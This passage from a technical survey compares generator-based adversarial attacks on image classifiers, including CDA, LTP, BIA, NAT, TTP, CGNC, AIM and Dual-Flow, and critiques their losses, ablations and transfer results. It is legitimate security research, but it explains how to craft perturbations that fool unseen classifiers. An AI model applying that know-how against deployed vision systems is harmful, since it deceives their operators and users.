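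Even so, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 this loss trained faster than plain cross-entropy and did better for most of the training run. This is probably because, as they explain, the logarithm stops a few badly misclassified pictures from dominating. A stronger starting gradient cannot explain the result. Their comparison covers only attacks on the classifier used in training, so it provides no evidence about transfer.

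### Is the relativistic gradient always larger?

Naseer and colleagues argued that their loss sends back larger gradients than plain cross-entropy and that this makes the attack stronger. The first half of the argument is correct under one condition. To see why, divide the top and bottom of each fraction by the reference class's term:

p = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(bₖ − b₀))

q = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(bₖ − b₀) × e^(a₀ − aₖ))

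Both sums now run over the other classes only. If the reference class is the surrogate's top class on the clean picture, a₀ is at least as large as every aₖ, so each factor e^(a₀ − aₖ) is at least 1. For any altered logits, the denominator of q is then at least as large as that of p, so q ≤ p and 1 − q ≥ 1 − p.

The proof sketched by Naseer and colleagues is less secure. One step assumes that the exponentials of the logit differences, summed over the wrong classes, exceed the exponentials of the altered logits, summed over the same classes. This is false when the clean logits of those classes are positive. In the example, with altered logits of 5, 4 and 1, the first sum is 8.4 and the second is 57.3. The conclusion still holds there, but for the reason given above.

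They also claimed that the relativistic gradient stays larger when the surrogate misclassifies the clean picture, but it can start smaller than the plain gradient. Suppose the first class is correct but the clean logits are 2, 8 and 1. If the true label is the reference, p is 0.002 and the plain gradient starts at 0.998, while the relativistic gradient starts at 0.667.

Using the surrogate's own top class as the reference, which the paper's definitions allow, means the proof's condition is always met. But if the surrogate misclassified the original image, the loss pushes the image away from a wrong label. The new label may even be the correct one, which would raise the fooling rate without producing an error.

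The second half of the argument, that larger gradients produce better attacks, has weaker support. Naseer and colleagues measured the gradients on 100 pictures during a per-image attack on VGG-16, not while training a generator. They trained their generators with Adam, which cancels much of any overall difference in gradient size. A conference reviewer of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* accepted the experiments but wrote that the paper failed to explain the fundamental reason for the benefit. A more even weighting of pictures, or the different treatment of the remaining classes, could explain a gain just as well as gradient size.

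### Does it transfer better?

To test the effect of the loss, Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings to attack ResNet-152, using either plain or relativistic cross-entropy. With a perturbation budget of 10, they measured fooling rates for four other classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs.

| Victim | Plain | Relativistic | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.21% | 86.95% | 7.74 |
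| VGG-19 | 78.96% | 85.88% | 6.92 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 69.32% | 77.81% | 8.49 |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.45% | 75.21% | 8.76 |

The gain is similar on all four victims, but these results are not independent because the same generator attacks every victim. One unusually good or bad training run would shift all four results, and the comparison does not include the variation across repeated runs.

A later comparison did not reproduce the gain. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, trained generators with different losses but otherwise identical settings. Each generator was trained on 20,000 pictures from ImageNet or COCO (a collection of everyday scenes), with five passes through the data and a perturbation budget of 10. The next table gives the average fooling rate on four victim models: DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet,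 ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

| Surrogate | Training pictures | Plain | Relativistic | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.6% | 74.1% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 | COCO | 77.8% | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 60.8% | 60.1% | 58.4% |
| VGG-19 | COCO | 59.8% | 58.1% | 60.2% |

Plain cross-entropy had a higher average than the relativistic loss in all four rows, though not on every victim. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ImageNet images, the relativistic loss did better on VGG-16 (89.5% against 86.0%) but much worse on DenseNet-121 (73.9% against 83.8%).

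The two studies differ in surrogate, training images, learning rate and length of training, any of which could affect the ranking. Weng and colleagues' notation is also ambiguous in the same way as the original. Their formula for the relativistic loss uses a symbol they define as softmax probabilities, but they refer to logits in the text. If their code subtracted probabilities, they tested a weaker loss than the one Naseer and colleagues analysed. On this evidence, the relativistic loss helped in one set-up, but a general advantage over plain cross-entropy remains unproven.

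The relativistic loss also does not explain most of CDA's advantage over GAP in attacks on the surrogate itself. Naseer and colleagues reported that, within a budget of 10, a CDA generator trained on ImageNet fooled its surrogate, VGG-16, on 99.75% of pictures, against 80.8% for GAP. Weng and colleagues reached 99.57% without the relativistic loss, using plain cross-entropy in a training set-up based on GAP's. One possible cause of GAP's lower rate is its logarithm, which weakens the gradient once a picture is fooled, but Weng and colleagues did not test this.

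### The tie to the surrogate's labels

All these losses need a reference class from the surrogate's list and depend on the surrogate's final scores, which limits what the generator can learn. ResNet-152, for example, computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits as weighted sums of 2,048 features. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and 1,000 logits have 999 independent differences. The features can therefore move in at least 1,049 independent directions without changing the plain, logarithmic or relativistic cross-entropy loss. A victim model with other classes may rely on those directions, but the generator gets no training signal to disturb them.

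The generator can also learn to push images toward a label that only the surrogate has. Another reviewer of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* noticed that the altered images shown all received the ImageNet label "jigsaw puzzle". A bird-species classifier has no such class, so a pattern that works by resembling a jigsaw puzzle has to confuse that classifier in some other way.

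Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained separate classifiers on each. Attacks still transferred to classes the surrogate had never learned, and the relativistic loss again did better than plain cross-entropy. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), who introduced the BIA method in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, argued that a loss on the last layer may overfit to the kind of pictures and classes the surrogate was trained on. They instead computed their loss on an intermediate layer, where comparing the clean and altered pictures requires no class label.

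## Why do later methods disturb internal features instead of the label?

LTP (2021) and BIA (2022) both compute their loss on a middle layer of the surrogate instead of on its final scores. They train the generator to change that layer's activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer, regardless of which label the surrogate predicts.

Both methods rest on the hypothesis that different networks compute similar features in their middle layers, and that only the last layers specialise in one set of labels. If so, a change to an image that disrupts the middle-layer features of one network should also disrupt those of another, so that the second network's later layers receive corrupted input.

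### Do classifiers share their middle layers?

In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (LTP), Nakka and Salzmann generated the input pattern that most activates each filter in several convolutional networks. Filters near the input responded to colours and edges, and filters near the output responded to whole objects. The filters in between responded to textures, which looked much alike from one network to the next.

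Nakka and Salzmann also measured the similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA) on 500 ImageNet pictures. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pictures that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.

| Layers compared | VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Attacked by LTP | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Latest measured | 0.45 | 0.74 |

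The VGG-16 column fits the hypothesis, but the last layers of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 are almost as similar as their middle layers. This may be because both networks learned the same 1,000 classes, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with different labels. The early layers also score high, but attacking them works badly because it takes larger changes to the pixels. A good layer to attack must therefore score high on similarity and also be one that a small change to the picture can disturb strongly.

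Transfer tests are more direct evidence. Nakka and Salzmann trained generators against each of five ImageNet classifiers and used them to attack the other four with a perturbation budget of 10. The average fooling rate was 86.8% for LTP, 76.5% for CDA and 73.5% for GAP. LTP's lead over CDA ranged from 2.7 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate to 16.7 with SqueezeNet.

The choice of layer explains only part of this success. When Nakka and Salzmann used the same feature loss in a ten-step per-image attack, the average fooling rate on other classifiers was 41.8%, far below the rate CDA's generator achieved with a loss on the final scores. Ten plain steps make a weak attack, but a gap this large suggests that much of the transfer comes from training one network on many images, which favours patterns that work widely.

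The hypothesis is also poorly supported outside convolutional networks. When Nakka and Alahi attacked seven transformer classifiers using VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTP fooled the classifiers on 15.5% of images, GAP on 16.0%, CDA on 17.9% and BIA on 18.9%. A loss on middle features therefore gave almost no advantage against transformers.

### Distance or direction

Let f be the surrogate's activations at the chosen layer for the clean picture, and g the activations for the altered one. LTP trains the generator to maximise the squared distance between them, ‖f − g‖². BIA, by Zhang and colleagues, instead minimises their cosine similarity,

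cos(f, g) = (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖),

which depends on the angle between the two vectors and not on their lengths.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, and the clean picture produces (3, 4), a vector of length 5.

| Altered activations | What changed | Squared distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | nothing | 0 | 1.0 |
| (6, 8) | length only | 25 | 1.0 |
| (5, 0) | direction only | 20 | 0.6 |

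Under LTP's loss, (6, 8) is the stronger attack, because 25 is more than 20. Under BIA's loss, (5, 0) is clearly stronger, and (6, 8) is no better than leaving the picture unchanged.

A reason to prefer BIA's ranking is that scaling a network's internal activations may not change the predicted label. Most layers in these networks multiply their inputs by weights, add a fixed offset and set negative results to zero. Apart from the offsets, doubling the input of such a layer doubles its output. Doubling every activation in the middle of the network could therefore roughly double every logit without changing which one is largest.

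In practice the difference seems small. In *FACL-Attack*, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) retrained both methods with the same generator architecture and VGG-16 as the surrogate. Average accuracy under attack was 49.9% for LTP and 49.7% for BIA on nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, and 22.3% for LTP and 24.2% for BIA on seven ImageNet classifiers. Real perturbations probably change length and direction together, so a generator trained on one loss usually also improves the other.

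Both losses have zero gradient when the altered activations equal the clean ones, which could keep training from starting. As with plain cross-entropy, the untrained generator's arbitrary output is enough to get it started. From then on, LTP's gradient on each activation is twice the distance that activation has moved, so the gradient is largest for the activations that have already moved furthest.

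### Which layer to attack

The attacker has to choose the layer before training, and no formula identifies the best one. For each surrogate, Nakka and Salzmann trained generators against about five layers, from the first to the last, using 10,000 pictures each time, and kept the layer whose generator fooled the other classifiers most often. This was the first convolution of the fourth block in VGG-16 and the third of four stages in ResNet-152.

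The first and last layers did worse in these tests. The best layer was nearly always the same for every victim, and stayed the same when the generator trained on comics or paintings instead of ImageNet photographs. The one exception came when Nakka and Salzmann attacked object detectors with a generator trained against VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs, where a later layer worked better. They concluded that one search per surrogate is enough, but did not claim that their layers were optimal and suggested that attacking several layers at once might work better.

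But these searches used surrogates trained on ImageNet, and most of the victims were ImageNet classifiers too. Zhang and colleagues tested BIA on a wider range of victims and found that the best layer depends on the kind of image the victim handles. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the results were:

| Victims | Best layer among those tested |
|---|---|
| Classifiers of small, simple pictures, such as CIFAR-10 | End of the first stage |
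| Classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft | End of the second stage |
| ImageNet classifiers | End of the fourth and last stage |

The last row contradicts the LTP ablation, in which late layers were a poor choice on ImageNet. The two searches used different losses and different amounts of training data, and either difference could explain the contradiction.

This dependence is a weakness for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. A layer chosen on ImageNet victims may be too deep for a classifier of another kind of image, and the attacker cannot check this without access to a similar classifier. Changing the surrogate's training data may also change which layer works best. Nakka and Salzmann attacked block 8 of a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, but block 12 of a DenseNet-121 trained on chest X-rays.

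### Guidance from frequencies

In FACL-Attack, Yang and colleagues object that LTP and BIA treat all parts of an image's content alike, although some parts vary more than others between kinds of image. They separate these parts by spatial frequency, using a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad gradients to the finest detail. They assume that the lowest and highest frequencies are specific to one kind of image and that the middle band carries information, such as shape, that many kinds share.

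The method adds two things to BIA's training:

1. It randomises half of the pictures in each batch before they reach the generator. It adds random noise, then multiplies every low and high frequency by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01.
2. It filters the clean and altered pictures into the middle band and the rest, and passes each part through the surrogate. An extra loss pushes the middle-band features of the two pictures apart and pulls the remaining features together.

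Each version in the ablation was trained three times, and the table gives average accuracy under attack with its standard deviation. One of the seven ImageNet classifiers is the surrogate.

| Training | Nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers | Seven ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| BIA's loss alone | 49.7% ± 1.2 | 24.2% ± 0.7 |
| With randomised pictures | 46.2% ± 0.2 | 20.3% ± 1.3 |
| With the frequency loss | 45.4% ± 0.4 | 20.7% ± 0.6 |
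| With both | 44.1% ± 1.3 | 19.7% ± 0.7 |

Each addition helps on its own. It is less clear whether the attacker needs both, because the last step lowers accuracy by only about one standard deviation.

The frequency-band explanation is weaker than the results. Randomising only the middle band should remove the information that the method tries to preserve, yet it still lowered accuracy on the nine classifiers to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise may be responsible. The noise has a standard deviation of 8, presumably on a scale of 0 to 255, and affects every frequency. A factor that differs from 1 by at most 1% is a very small change by comparison.

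### Guidance from text

The same three researchers, Yang, Jeong and Yoon, tried another approach, PDCL-Attack, in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024). The features of a single surrogate may be too narrow a guide to what unknown victims have learned, so they added CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar vectors. The vector for the text "a photo of a dog" should lie near those of photographs, sketches and paintings of dogs.

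The method keeps BIA's loss on the surrogate and adds a loss on CLIP's vectors, all scaled to length 1. Let v be the vector of the altered picture, t the vector of its true label's text, and w the vector of a wrong label's text. To choose the wrong label, the method draws 16 classes at random and takes the one least similar to the clean picture. The added loss is

‖v − w‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖v − t‖)².

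Minimising the first term draws the altered picture towards the wrong text. The second term pushes it away from the true text, but only while the distance between them is below 1, which for vectors of length 1 means a cosine above 0.5. In CLIP, the cosine between even a matching picture and text is typically only about 0.3, so the second term may rarely have any effect. The published ablation does not test the two terms separately.

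Yang and colleagues tested the wording of the text. On the same nine classifiers, average accuracy under attack was 51.1% for plain BIA and 46.7% with the added loss and the phrase "a photo of a" before the class name. Other hand-written phrases gave between 46.1% and 47.8%. Replacing the phrase with 16 learned vectors, first trained to help CLIP classify ImageNet pictures, lowered accuracy to 43.9%, while four learned vectors gave 45.4%. The whole method clearly improves on BIA, but the smaller differences are about as large as the variation between training runs in the FACL-Attack ablation.

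These gains required about 33 hours of training, compared with 12 for BIA, and the true label of every training picture, which LTP and BIA do not need. FACL-Attack reached almost the same accuracy, 44.1%, without CLIP or labels. CLIP's image encoder also acts as a second surrogate, and training against several surrogates was already known to help. The ablation does not include a version with an ordinary second classifier in CLIP's place, so it is hard to say how much the text contributes.

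### One channel at a time

Nakka and Alahi found a different fault in LTP and BIA. Their generators put nearly the same circular pattern on every picture. To find out why, they measured how far LTP moved each of the 512 channels in the attacked layer of VGG-16. A channel, which they call a neuron, is the output of one filter. One channel moved a lot, a handful moved moderately, and 424 (83%) hardly changed. The eight that moved most all respond to similar circular textures.

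LTP's gradient may explain this pattern. It is largest for the activations that have already moved furthest, so a channel that moves more than the others early on will tend to move further ahead. BIA's loss does not have this property in the same form, but its generator still learned a similar pattern.

NAT replaces the single generator with many, each trained to maximise the squared distance on one channel only. Training 512 generators in full would cost too much, so Nakka and Alahi proceeded in stages:

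1. They trained a generator for every channel on about 3% of ImageNet, which took 15 minutes each, or 128 hours in total.
2. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled DenseNet-121.
3. They trained the best 40 on all of ImageNet.

An attack with one query uses only the generator ranked first, which targets channel 250. Results for individual channels suggest that which channel a generator disturbs matters more than how many it disturbs. If LTP's fault were that it disturbs too few channels, a generator aimed at a single channel should not correct it. The table gives fooling rates on four ImageNet classifiers.

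| Victim | LTP | Channel 241 | Channel 250 | Channel 329 | Channel 391 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 68.5% | 66.7% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 94.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 84.6% | 85.7% | 91.0% | 89.4% | 94.7% |
| SqueezeNet | 86.0% | 87.0% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.2% | 38.0% | 49.8% | 48.4% | 42.0% |

The generator for channel 241 produces a pattern much like LTP's and has similar fooling rates. LTP therefore seems to attack a single texture, and not the one that transfers best. If so, NAT's advantage with a single query comes mostly from trying every channel and keeping a good one.

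The ranking is still imperfect. Channel 391 did best on 23 of the 41 ImageNet classifiers tested, but it came only sixth in the DenseNet-121 ranking after the short training. The method does not need a second classifier, though. When the channels are ranked on VGG-16 itself, channel 329 comes first, and it beats LTP on all four victims in the table.

### The comparison on birds, cars and aircraft

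Nakka and Alahi also attacked the nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, using generators trained on ImageNet against VGG-16 and a budget of 10. The figures are average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Method | Loss computed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 90.8% |
| CDA | Final scores | 70.7% |
| GAP | Final scores | 69.8% |
| BIA | Middle layer | 50.9% |
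| LTP | Middle layer | 50.0% |
| FACL-Attack | Middle layer, by frequency | 44.1% |
| NAT, one query | One channel of a middle layer | 40.9% |

The largest step in the table, about 19 points, is from losses on final scores to losses on a middle layer. None of these victim classifiers uses ImageNet's labels, so this is the best support for the idea that middle features carry over to other sets of classes. However, classifiers like these usually start from ImageNet weights, so they may have inherited their middle features rather than learned them independently.

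Differences of a few points are less reliable. GAP's 69.8% comes from Nakka and Alahi's retraining, while Yang and colleagues measured 79.3% on the same classifiers, a difference large enough to reverse the order of GAP and CDA. Nakka and Alahi copied the FACL-Attack results from the original publication and swapped the car and aircraft values, but this does not affect the average.

The table also leaves out a stronger version of BIA. Zhang and colleagues had already brought BIA's average on these classifiers down to 40.7% with an optional module for unfamiliar kinds of image. That is level with NAT's one-query result and better than both FACL-Attack and PDCL-Attack.

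Choosing a better surrogate helps the attacker more than any of these refinements does on VGG-16. When Zhang and colleagues trained plain BIA against DenseNet-169 instead of VGG-16, average accuracy fell from 51.1% to 29.2%. This may be partly because DenseNet-169 is closer in design to the victims, which are all variants of ResNet or related networks.

### Ten or forty attempts

With more queries, NAT reduces the nine classifiers' average accuracy much further, to 18.0% with 10 queries and 12.4% with 40. For each picture, Nakka and Alahi produce up to 10 or 40 altered versions, one from each generator in order of rank, and count the attack as successful if at least one fools the victim classifier.

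This threat model differs from the one-query test because the attacker must be able to submit many versions of the same picture. The attacker must also see the victim model's predictions to know which version worked or when to stop. A system that limits repeated submissions, or reacts to the first suspicious one, would prevent much of the gain.

Counting the best of several attempts also improves the score of almost any attack that varies its output. Two attempts, each as strong as NAT's first, would lower average accuracy to about 17.9% if they succeeded independently. NAT needs ten attempts to reach that accuracy, so its generators often succeed on the same images. Nakka and Alahi acknowledge that some of the selected channels may respond to similar textures.

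The other methods in the comparison had only one attempt. A fair test would give LTP ten attempts too, for example with generators trained against different layers or surrogates. Without that test, we cannot tell how much of the drop from 40.9% to 18.0% comes from attacking separate channels and how much from making more attempts.

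## How can a generator force a label the attacker chose?

Feature objectives such as LTP's and BIA's only push an image away from its original features, whereas a targeted attack has to push it towards a chosen class. An unknown victim model may recognise that class by different features than the surrogate does. Most targeted generators therefore receive extra information about what the target class looks like.

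### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the victim returns any of the 999 wrong labels, so it can fool several classifiers even if each makes a different mistake. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim returns the attacker's chosen label, and a change that makes the surrogate predict "bus" may make the victim predict "truck".

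*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how well attacks on individual pictures transfer. The average for targeted attacks was 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, and no picture exceeded 0.6. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2020), Zhao, Liu and Larson tested 100 altered pictures on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels. Their best attack removed the correct label from the list for 51% of the pictures, but added the chosen label for only 18%.

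Some target classes are also easier to force than others. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the same attack succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target was the class ranked second on the clean picture, but only 52.8% when it was the lowest-ranked class. Success rates from studies with different target classes are therefore hard to compare.

### TTP: one generator per class

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) introduced TTP, which trains a separate generator for each target class. GAP and CDA can also train a generator for a chosen class, using a cross-entropy loss. Naseer and colleagues objected that this loss fits the generator to one surrogate's class boundaries, which differ between classifiers. TTP instead trains the generator to make the surrogate's outputs for altered images match its outputs for real photographs of the target class.

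Each training step works as follows:

1. The attacker draws a batch of ordinary pictures and a batch of photographs of the target class.
2. The generator alters the ordinary pictures, along with rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of them. The method slightly blurs the results and clips them to the budget.
3. The frozen surrogate processes the altered pictures and the target photographs, and the method applies softmax to each output.
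4. The loss compares the two sets of outputs.

The main part of the loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If p is the output for an altered picture and q the output for a target photograph, TTP adds the divergence in both directions:

Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ) + Σ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ) = Σ (pₖ − qₖ) log(pₖ / qₖ).

An invented example with the target "bus" shows how this differs from cross-entropy.

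| Picture | Bus | Truck | Cat | Cross-entropy for "bus" | TTP's main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph of a bus | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Altered picture A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Altered picture B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

Cross-entropy favours an image that the surrogate labels "bus" with near certainty. TTP favours an image that the surrogate scores partly as "truck", because it scores real buses that way too. Another classifier probably also treats buses and trucks as similar, whereas the near-certain "bus" score may depend on a peculiarity of the surrogate.

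TTP adds the same loss for the rotated, cropped and recoloured copies. Another term computes cosine similarities within a batch, both between the altered pictures and their altered copies and between the target photographs, then uses the KL divergence to make the two patterns of similarity match.

None of these terms needs a class label, so the surrogate's outputs need not be class scores. Naseer and colleagues also trained TTP against MoCo, a network that had learned its features from unlabelled pictures. This attack transferred better than GAP and CDA did with a classifier trained on labelled pictures. The attacker must still know what the target photographs show, and Naseer and colleagues used 1,300 of them per class.

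The method is described as matching distributions, but its formula compares each altered picture with a single target photograph from the batch. The generator probably learns a compromise between many such photographs rather than the full variety of the class.

The next table gives targeted success rates, averaged over ten target classes and four victims at a budget of 16.

| Surrogate | GAP | CDA | TTP |
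|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 11.4% | 11.6% | 37.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.2% | 46.8% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.2% | 69.4% | 79.7% |

TTP outperforms the other methods with every surrogate, but replacing VGG-19 with ResNet-50 helps each method more than replacing CDA with TTP does. In an ablation on a victim model that is hard to fool, TTP's main loss alone achieved more than twice the success rate of GAP or CDA. Adding the altered copies raised the success rate much further, so part of TTP's lead comes from data augmentation, which could also help other losses.

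### C-GSP: one generator for many classes

An attacker needs 1,000 TTP generators, one per class, to be able to target any ImageNet class. C-GSP, introduced by Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, instead uses a single generator with a second input that specifies the target.

The generator's second input is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the target class. A small network converts this vector into a shorter list of numbers, which the generator appends to the image's features at every position. During training, each image gets a random target, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy for that target.

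C-GSP also replaces clipping with the formula ε × tanh(output), which keeps every change within the budget ε. With a budget of 16, an output of 1 becomes a change of 12.2, and an output of 3 becomes 15.9. Clipping blocks the gradient for any value beyond the limit, while tanh only weakens it.

With eight target classes and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, one C-GSP generator achieved an average success rate of 51.1% on six victim models, compared with 45.1% for eight separate CDA generators. C-GSP also handles the perturbation budget and the blurring differently, so the gap does not show that sharing a generator across classes helps.

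The success rate falls as one generator has to cover more classes, which *Everywhere Attack* (2025) attributes to the generator's limited capacity. Yang and colleagues therefore divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 20 groups of 50 and trained a generator for each group, which is the "hierarchical" part of the method. Similar classes interfered with each other during training, so the team chose each group with a random procedure that favours dissimilar classes. The procedure measures similarity by comparing the weights that the surrogate's last layer uses for each class.

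With targets from all 1,000 classes, the 20 generators averaged 29.1% on the six victims. A per-image attack with 300 steps averaged 2.0%.

### CGNC: describing the target in words

A one-hot vector specifies a class but doesn't describe it. The vectors for "bus" and "truck" are as different as those for "bus" and "goldfish". Fang, Kong and colleagues, in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024), replaced it with the vector that CLIP computes for a text such as "a photo of a bus". Their method, CGNC, uses this vector in two places. The first half of the generator combines a compressed version with the image's features at several scales, and the second half receives the full vector through cross-attention:

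Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Here Q comes from the image's features, K and V come from the text, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The softmax sets how strongly each part of the image uses each text vector. CGNC has only one text vector per picture, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. So if each picture attends only to its own text, the layer adds the same transformed text vector to every part of the image, whatever the picture shows. Its benefit may come simply from giving the second half of the generator direct access to the text vector.

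The ablation helps separate the changes. These are average success rates on Inception-v3, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and eight targets.

| Generator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| C-GSP | 41.8% |
| CGNC with one-hot vectors, no cross-attention | 51.7% |
| CGNC with text, no cross-attention | 53.6% |
| Full CGNC | 59.7% |

CGNC keeps more than half of its lead over C-GSP without CLIP. Other changes to the architecture or training must explain that part of the lead, perhaps its data augmentation. Replacing one-hot vectors with text adds only about two points.

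CGNC's overall lead is also uncertain. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Fang and colleagues report an average success rate 10.1 points above C-GSP's, but their C-GSP figures for two of the six victims are 20 and 30 points lower than the original C-GSP paper's. Using the original figures reduces the lead to 1.7 points, or from 17.9 to 11.4 points with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Fang and colleagues may have tested different versions of these two victims, which would make their lower figures the fairer comparison.

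CGNC handles large numbers of classes better than C-GSP. Fang and colleagues found that five CGNC generators, each covering 200 classes, performed about as well as 20 C-GSP generators.

| Method | Classes per generator | Generators for 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| TTP | 1 | 1,000 |
| C-GSP | 50 | 20 |
| CGNC | 200 | 5 |

The group sizes are adjustable and are a compromise between success rate and the amount of training required. An earlier method called MAN covered all 1,000 classes with one generator, but its attacks transferred poorly.

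Even with only eight classes, a shared generator is less effective than one specialised for a single class. Fang and colleagues fixed a trained CGNC generator's text input to one class and trained it for five more passes through the data. They also erased random squares of the perturbation during this training to stop the generator relying on one part of the picture. The average success rate rose from 52.8% to 70.0% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and from 58.4% to 68.8% with ResNet-152. An attacker interested in only a few classes would therefore do better to specialise the generator.

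### AIM: showing the generator an example

Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, guide the generator with a picture of the target class, which can be a randomly chosen photograph. Their Semantic Injection Module resizes this guiding picture to fit a layer of the generator and computes two numbers from it, α and β, for each activation f in that layer. It then replaces f with

(1 + α) f + β.

For example, if f is 2, α is 0.5 and β is 1, the new activation is 4. The guiding picture can thus strengthen, weaken or shift the features the generator uses to build its perturbation.

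The training loss has two parts. One acts on the surrogate's logits:

½ ‖a − t‖² + ½ max(0, m − ‖a − c‖)²,

where a, t and c are the logits for the altered, guiding and clean pictures. The first term pulls the altered picture towards the guiding picture. The second pushes it away from the clean picture, but only until their logits are a distance m apart, and m is just 0.2. A change in logits from (8, 2, 1) to (5, 4, 1) is already a distance of 3.6, so the second term probably has almost no effect.

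The other part of the loss, the feature loss, acts on a middle layer, as in BIA. It lowers the altered picture's cosine similarity to the clean picture and raises its similarity to the guiding picture. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the average success rate on ten classifiers was 16.5% with the logit loss alone, 42.1% with the feature loss alone and 61.5% with both.

The table compares AIM with earlier generators at a budget of 16, again with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. It leaves out the results on the surrogate itself.

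| Method | Six convolutional victims | Three transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CDA | 48.0% | 3.3% |
| GAP | 48.3% | 3.8% |
| TTP | 51.8% | 5.8% |
| AIM | 75.7% | 21.0% |

With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, AIM reached a 24.4% success rate on the transformers, compared with 5.9% for TTP. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) had already reported average success rates of up to 13.8% on transformers for per-image attacks, although with different targets and victim models.

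These results cover only three target classes: great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. The comparison also leaves out CGNC and per-image attacks designed for targeted transfer. For the owl, hand-picked guiding pictures raised the average success rate from 57.2% to as much as 65.1%, so the result depends partly on which guiding picture is used. The module increased the time per image from 3.0 to 7.8 milliseconds.

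In principle, an attacker could choose a new target by supplying a different guiding picture. But Li and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, so AIM as tested would still need 1,000 generators for ImageNet to cover all of its classes.

### Targeted generators built on diffusion models

*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) turns Stable Diffusion into a targeted generator for several classes. The unmodified model first moves the picture a quarter of the way towards noise in six steps. A fine-tuned copy then brings it back in another six steps, guided by CLIP's vector for the target class. Finally, the method clips the result to the perturbation budget. Dual-Flow needs many more calculations than a single pass through an ordinary generator, but unlike the diffusion attacks that search for a change to each picture, it uses no classifier gradients after training.

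With a perturbation budget of 16 and eight target classes, Dual-Flow's success rate averaged 74.0% across six victim models when Inception-v3 was the surrogate, against 52.8% for CGNC. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the averages were 70.8% and 58.4%. Dual-Flow did worse than CGNC on the surrogates themselves, which suggests that it adapts less to their peculiarities. Specialising Dual-Flow for one class added only about two to three points, so sharing one model across classes seems to lower the success rate less for this much larger model.

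Chen and colleagues also rescaled the perturbations to the full range of pixel values and gave them to classifiers without the original images. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the six victim classifiers assigned the target class to 72.0% of Dual-Flow's perturbations, but to only 13.8% of CGNC's. Targeted transfer therefore seems to depend on generating features of the target class that many classifiers recognise.

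*Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses a diffusion model, but only to describe the target. CGNC spreads one text vector evenly across the image's features. This method instead generates a two-dimensional feature map from the target label, so the generator receives information about how the target's features are arranged in space.

### Do generators beat per-image attacks?

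In early comparisons, researchers typically stopped per-image attacks after 20 or fewer steps, which is enough for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one. Zhao and colleagues used 300 steps and replaced cross-entropy with a simpler loss that raises the target's logit. The cross-entropy gradient fades once the surrogate assigns the target label high confidence, but the gradient of the logit loss stays constant, so the attack can keep strengthening the target's features.

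With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, this Logit attack succeeded on 29.3% of pictures after 20 steps and on 72.5% after 300. With cross-entropy, the rate rose only from 26.9% to 42.6%. Which approach is better depends on the surrogate and the budget:

| Surrogate | Budget | Victims | Generator | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | DenseNet-121 | TTP, 79.6% | 75.9% |
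| Four ResNets | 16 | DenseNet-121 | TTP, 92.9% | 99.4% |
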